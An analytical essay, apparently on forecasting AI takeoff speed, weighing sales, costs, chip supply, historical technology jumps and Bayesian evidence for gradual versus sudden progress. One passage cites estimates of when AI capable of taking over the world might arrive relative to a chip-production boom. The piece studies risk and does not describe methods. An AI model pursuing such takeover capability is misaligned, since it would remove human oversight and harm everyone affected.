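Sales are the easiest to follow. Language models had paying users long before they could do most professional work, so by this test their arrival has been gradual. Brain emulations have no customers, which is to be expected whether the method will succeed suddenly or never work. Growing sales are therefore evidence against a sudden arrival by the method being sold, but a lack of sales is only weak evidence for one.

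A jump in performance may not bring a jump in value for money. AI Impacts illustrates this with a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Hanson's first emulation, which costs more to run than any human's wages, would be similar. The cost of the first working system therefore matters as well as its ability.

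Data on this cost are starting to appear for AI research. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year, comparable to a professional's salary. But these researchers are still working, so the figure is the cost of assisting them rather than replacing them.

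Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate what a replacement might cost. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, enough for 20 million such working days, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. At $10 per million tokens, a working day would cost $5, or $100 if that estimate is twenty times too low. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If that assumption holds, trained networks would arrive gradually and still pass the test for a sudden takeoff.

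Chips are the scarce input. New chip factories take a long time to build, and a boom in building them would also be a public sign that AI was transforming the economy. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether AI will raise chip production more than tenfold above its long-run trend before any AI is capable of taking over the world. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI capable of takeover would come first, provided that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040. They do not count factories that switch from phone chips to AI chips. When they wrote, AI accounted for only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, so output of AI chips could double a few times without any new factories.

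A participant in the discussion objected that hardware, algorithms and spending have always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms should start to advance much faster than the other two. A boom in chip factories would support that objection. If there is no boom, software may be advancing without more chips, or AI may not yet be useful enough to justify building the factories.

Leads are harder to interpret because the same lead in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. At today's pace, that is a modest gap. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. An observer should therefore compare what the leader and the rival can do, since the lead in months might not change. Any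 model that a company uses only internally would make the true lead longer than the public one.

For emulation, the time between the first emulated fly or young fish and the first emulated mouse would give an early hint about the time between mouse and human, which won't be observable for years. If a mouse emulation followed within months, the obstacle was probably a lack of understanding, and a human emulation might also come quickly. If it took ten years because computers had to become cheaper, a human emulation would probably be delayed as well.

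### How often other technologies have jumped

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for examples, and searching the web for graphs with abrupt rises. They then pursued the ones they could find data for.

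They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at that rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

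AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) counts 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%). Ten events caused these jumps, and Grace (2020) describes each event in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

- The Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun were far larger or more powerful than anything before them. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Some of these may have been possible earlier, had anyone wanted them enough.
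- Two telegraph cables replaced ships as the fastest way to send a short message across the Atlantic.
- Nuclear weapons and a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, came from new physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.
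- The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile passed a threshold.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic is a close parallel to brain emulation. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner, but only for a few hundred feet. For 16 years aeroplanes became faster and flew further without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. The first to fly the whole distance, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best ship. Similarly, chips can get cheaper for decades without producing a working emulation, and when the neuroscience is ready, emulation benefits from all that progress at once.

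Grace thinks people could have foreseen the jump in speed that missiles brought. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean, and rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. Anyone following both trends could have predicted that the speed record would leap as soon as rockets had the range. The equivalent for emulation is to follow the price of chips and the accuracy of small brain models, even while neither yields a product anyone would buy. This would work less well for a jump like that of nuclear weapons, because people built them soon after realising they were possible.

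In the trends AI Impacts studied, the chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2% over twenty years. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But 14% of the progress in these trends came from such jumps. For a field moving as fast as AI, that share may be a better guide than the yearly rate, because AI could make many centuries' worth of ordinary improvement in a decade.

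Large jumps, including the less robust ones, occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. If AI follows the same pattern, a large jump on one narrow test would be unsurprising, but a large jump in the value of the work AI does would be rare.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

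These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the study measures jumps in years of previous progress. If AI had gone overnight from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to the models of late 2026, the study would have left out the jump because it amounted to only about four years of progress. Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion would consider that jump enormous.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

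AI Impacts has also reviewed the arguments that AI is an exception and found none of them convincing. It would take the idea of one simple algorithm for intelligence more seriously if there were strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than others. Byrnes argues that intelligence is that simple, but there is not yet evidence from the history of technology that simple inventions cause jumps more often.

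### Signs that software alone could bring a fast takeoff

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists observations that would make its author expect AI to improve its own software faster and faster without more chips. The author also says how much weight each observation deserves.

| Sign | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limit | Strong |
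| A good trial shows that research labour brings compounding gains | Strong |
| Academics or Chinese companies with few chips keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Methods from small experiments also work at large scale | Strong |
| Companies with less compute keep up by having better staff | Medium |
| AI that writes code makes companies much more productive | Weak |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves especially useful | Weak |
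| Major inventions keep arriving at the same intervals | Fairly weak |
| Neuroscientists find evidence of much more efficient ways to learn | Fairly weak |

The author treats faster coding as weak evidence because, once AI writes all the code, progress will probably be limited mainly by the judgement needed to choose good research ideas. Today's rate of progress is also weak evidence about future inventions, because it gives little indication of how hard later ideas will be to find.

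The most informative sign on the list would be progress that still accelerated after chip supply levelled off. Better or more numerous researchers would then be the likelier cause. The author notes that faster progress alone would not show that researchers caused it, because companies have been adding chips at the same time. Chip supply is still growing fast, so this sign has not appeared yet.

The evidence on small experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable advances helped mainly at large scale, but Anthropic has trained some leading models with relatively little compute.

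A direct experiment would be better than waiting for a shortage. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. The result could completely change the forecast. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the central estimates of r in that post are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. But the growing supply of chips produced part of that return.

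The post infers that compute contributes about two-thirds of the effect and labour one-third, based on the share of research money that companies spend on compute. If the number of chips stays fixed, each estimate of r falls to a third of its value, between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would slow down. In the discussion of Greenblatt and Mallen's essay, Greenblatt instead guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, that implies a contribution of 0.4 from compute and 0.6 from labour. With that labour share, the same estimates become 0.7 to 1.1, so progress might accelerate.

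An experiment could distinguish these estimates by giving teams a tenth of the usual chips. The teams would work about 2.5 times more slowly if Greenblatt's guess is right, and about 4.6 times more slowly if compute contributes two-thirds. The trial would have to last long enough for the teams to adapt, and it still could not show what happens when labour grows a millionfold. Only a few companies could run it at the scale of the largest models.

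Even a real acceleration would be hard to see from outside at first. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider a case where AI has fully automated the research, r is about 1.4 and no other bottleneck slows progress. The first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

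Someone watching this would see three doublings, or an eightfold gain, in the first ten and a half months, compared with about a fivefold gain at a steady pace. Past estimates of software progress, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate, have been too uncertain to reliably distinguish an eightfold gain from a fivefold one. Yet progress would become ten times as fast within the following seven months.

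Companies could see the change sooner in their own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track the number of human researchers, how they divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to machines instead of people. Companies could also run trials that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, and outsiders could estimate some from public information. No single figure would be enough. For example, a company might cut its research staff because AI had replaced them or because it was short of money.

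According to the LessWrong post, some evidence should appear within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter doubted that such observations could ever be decisive, because an explosion may depend on some mental ability that people cannot increase much but a future AI could, such as learning from far fewer experiments. On this view, if AI as good as human researchers fails to start an explosion, that shows only that its abilities were not enough, and the next advance might still start one.

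The author replied that early AI researchers will probably work much as people do, so a poor return on their work would make an explosion less likely. This argument is reasonable for language models but less useful for a method that works differently.

### Why smooth progress cannot rule out a later jump

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should change someone's mind. The odds of one view against another are multiplied by how many times more likely the observation would be if the first view were right than if the second were.

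Suppose you think a gradual route and a sudden one are equally likely. You then see another year in which AI improves in small steps and sells well. Say this had a 0.9 chance of happening if the route is gradual and 0.3 if it is sudden. The probability of a gradual route rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

But people who expect a jump from a method that nobody has found also expect today's AI to improve smoothly in the meantime. If they too give the observation a 0.9 chance, the probability of each view is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), which is still 50%, so the observation doesn't help decide between them.

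Most people who are unsure should consider both kinds of jump, so the next table starts with a 50% chance of a gradual route, a 25% chance of a jump from today's method, and a 25% chance of a jump from an undiscovered method. It uses the same invented numbers and treats each year as independent evidence.

| View | At the start | After one smooth year | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual route | 50% | 60% | 66% |
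| Today's method will jump | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| An undiscovered method will jump | 25% | 30% | 33% |

Smooth progress nearly rules out a sudden jump by today's method. It also makes a sudden jump by an undiscovered method slightly more likely, because smooth years are as likely before such a jump as they are on a gradual route. This evidence alone cannot raise the probability of a gradual route above two-thirds, however many smooth years follow.

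Other evidence can distinguish the two views if people who expect a new method say where today's AI will stall. Suppose they think its yearly sales will stop growing somewhere between $10 billion and $10 trillion, with an equal chance in each tenfold range. They therefore give sales a two-thirds chance of passing $100 billion and a one-third chance of passing $1 trillion. If both are certain on the gradual view, someone who started at even odds would give that view 60% once sales passed $100 billion and 75% once they passed $1 trillion. If sales passed $10 trillion, the predicted stall would be wrong. If people who expect a new method name no limit, sales can't be evidence for or against their view.

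Several observations would count against Byrnes's forecast:

- A language model enters an unfamiliar field, learns from its own mistakes for a year and keeps producing new ideas. This could happen before anyone finds a brain-like method.
- The new method has still not appeared by 2050. His forecast would look weaker still if neuroscientists by then understood how the cortex learns.
- A brain-like system works poorly at first and sells for years while engineers improve it. He would then be right about the method and wrong about the jump.
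- A large company spends thousands of person-years on research after the first impressive result, instead of his 30 at most, without reaching superintelligence.

The last two tests can begin only after the new method exists. If Byrnes is right about the speed, people would then have at most two years to act on the results. The first test is therefore the most useful as a warning, but both sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as success.

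The gradual view is easier to refute. It would be false if a little-known method with no customers led within a few months to a machine that could do most professional jobs.
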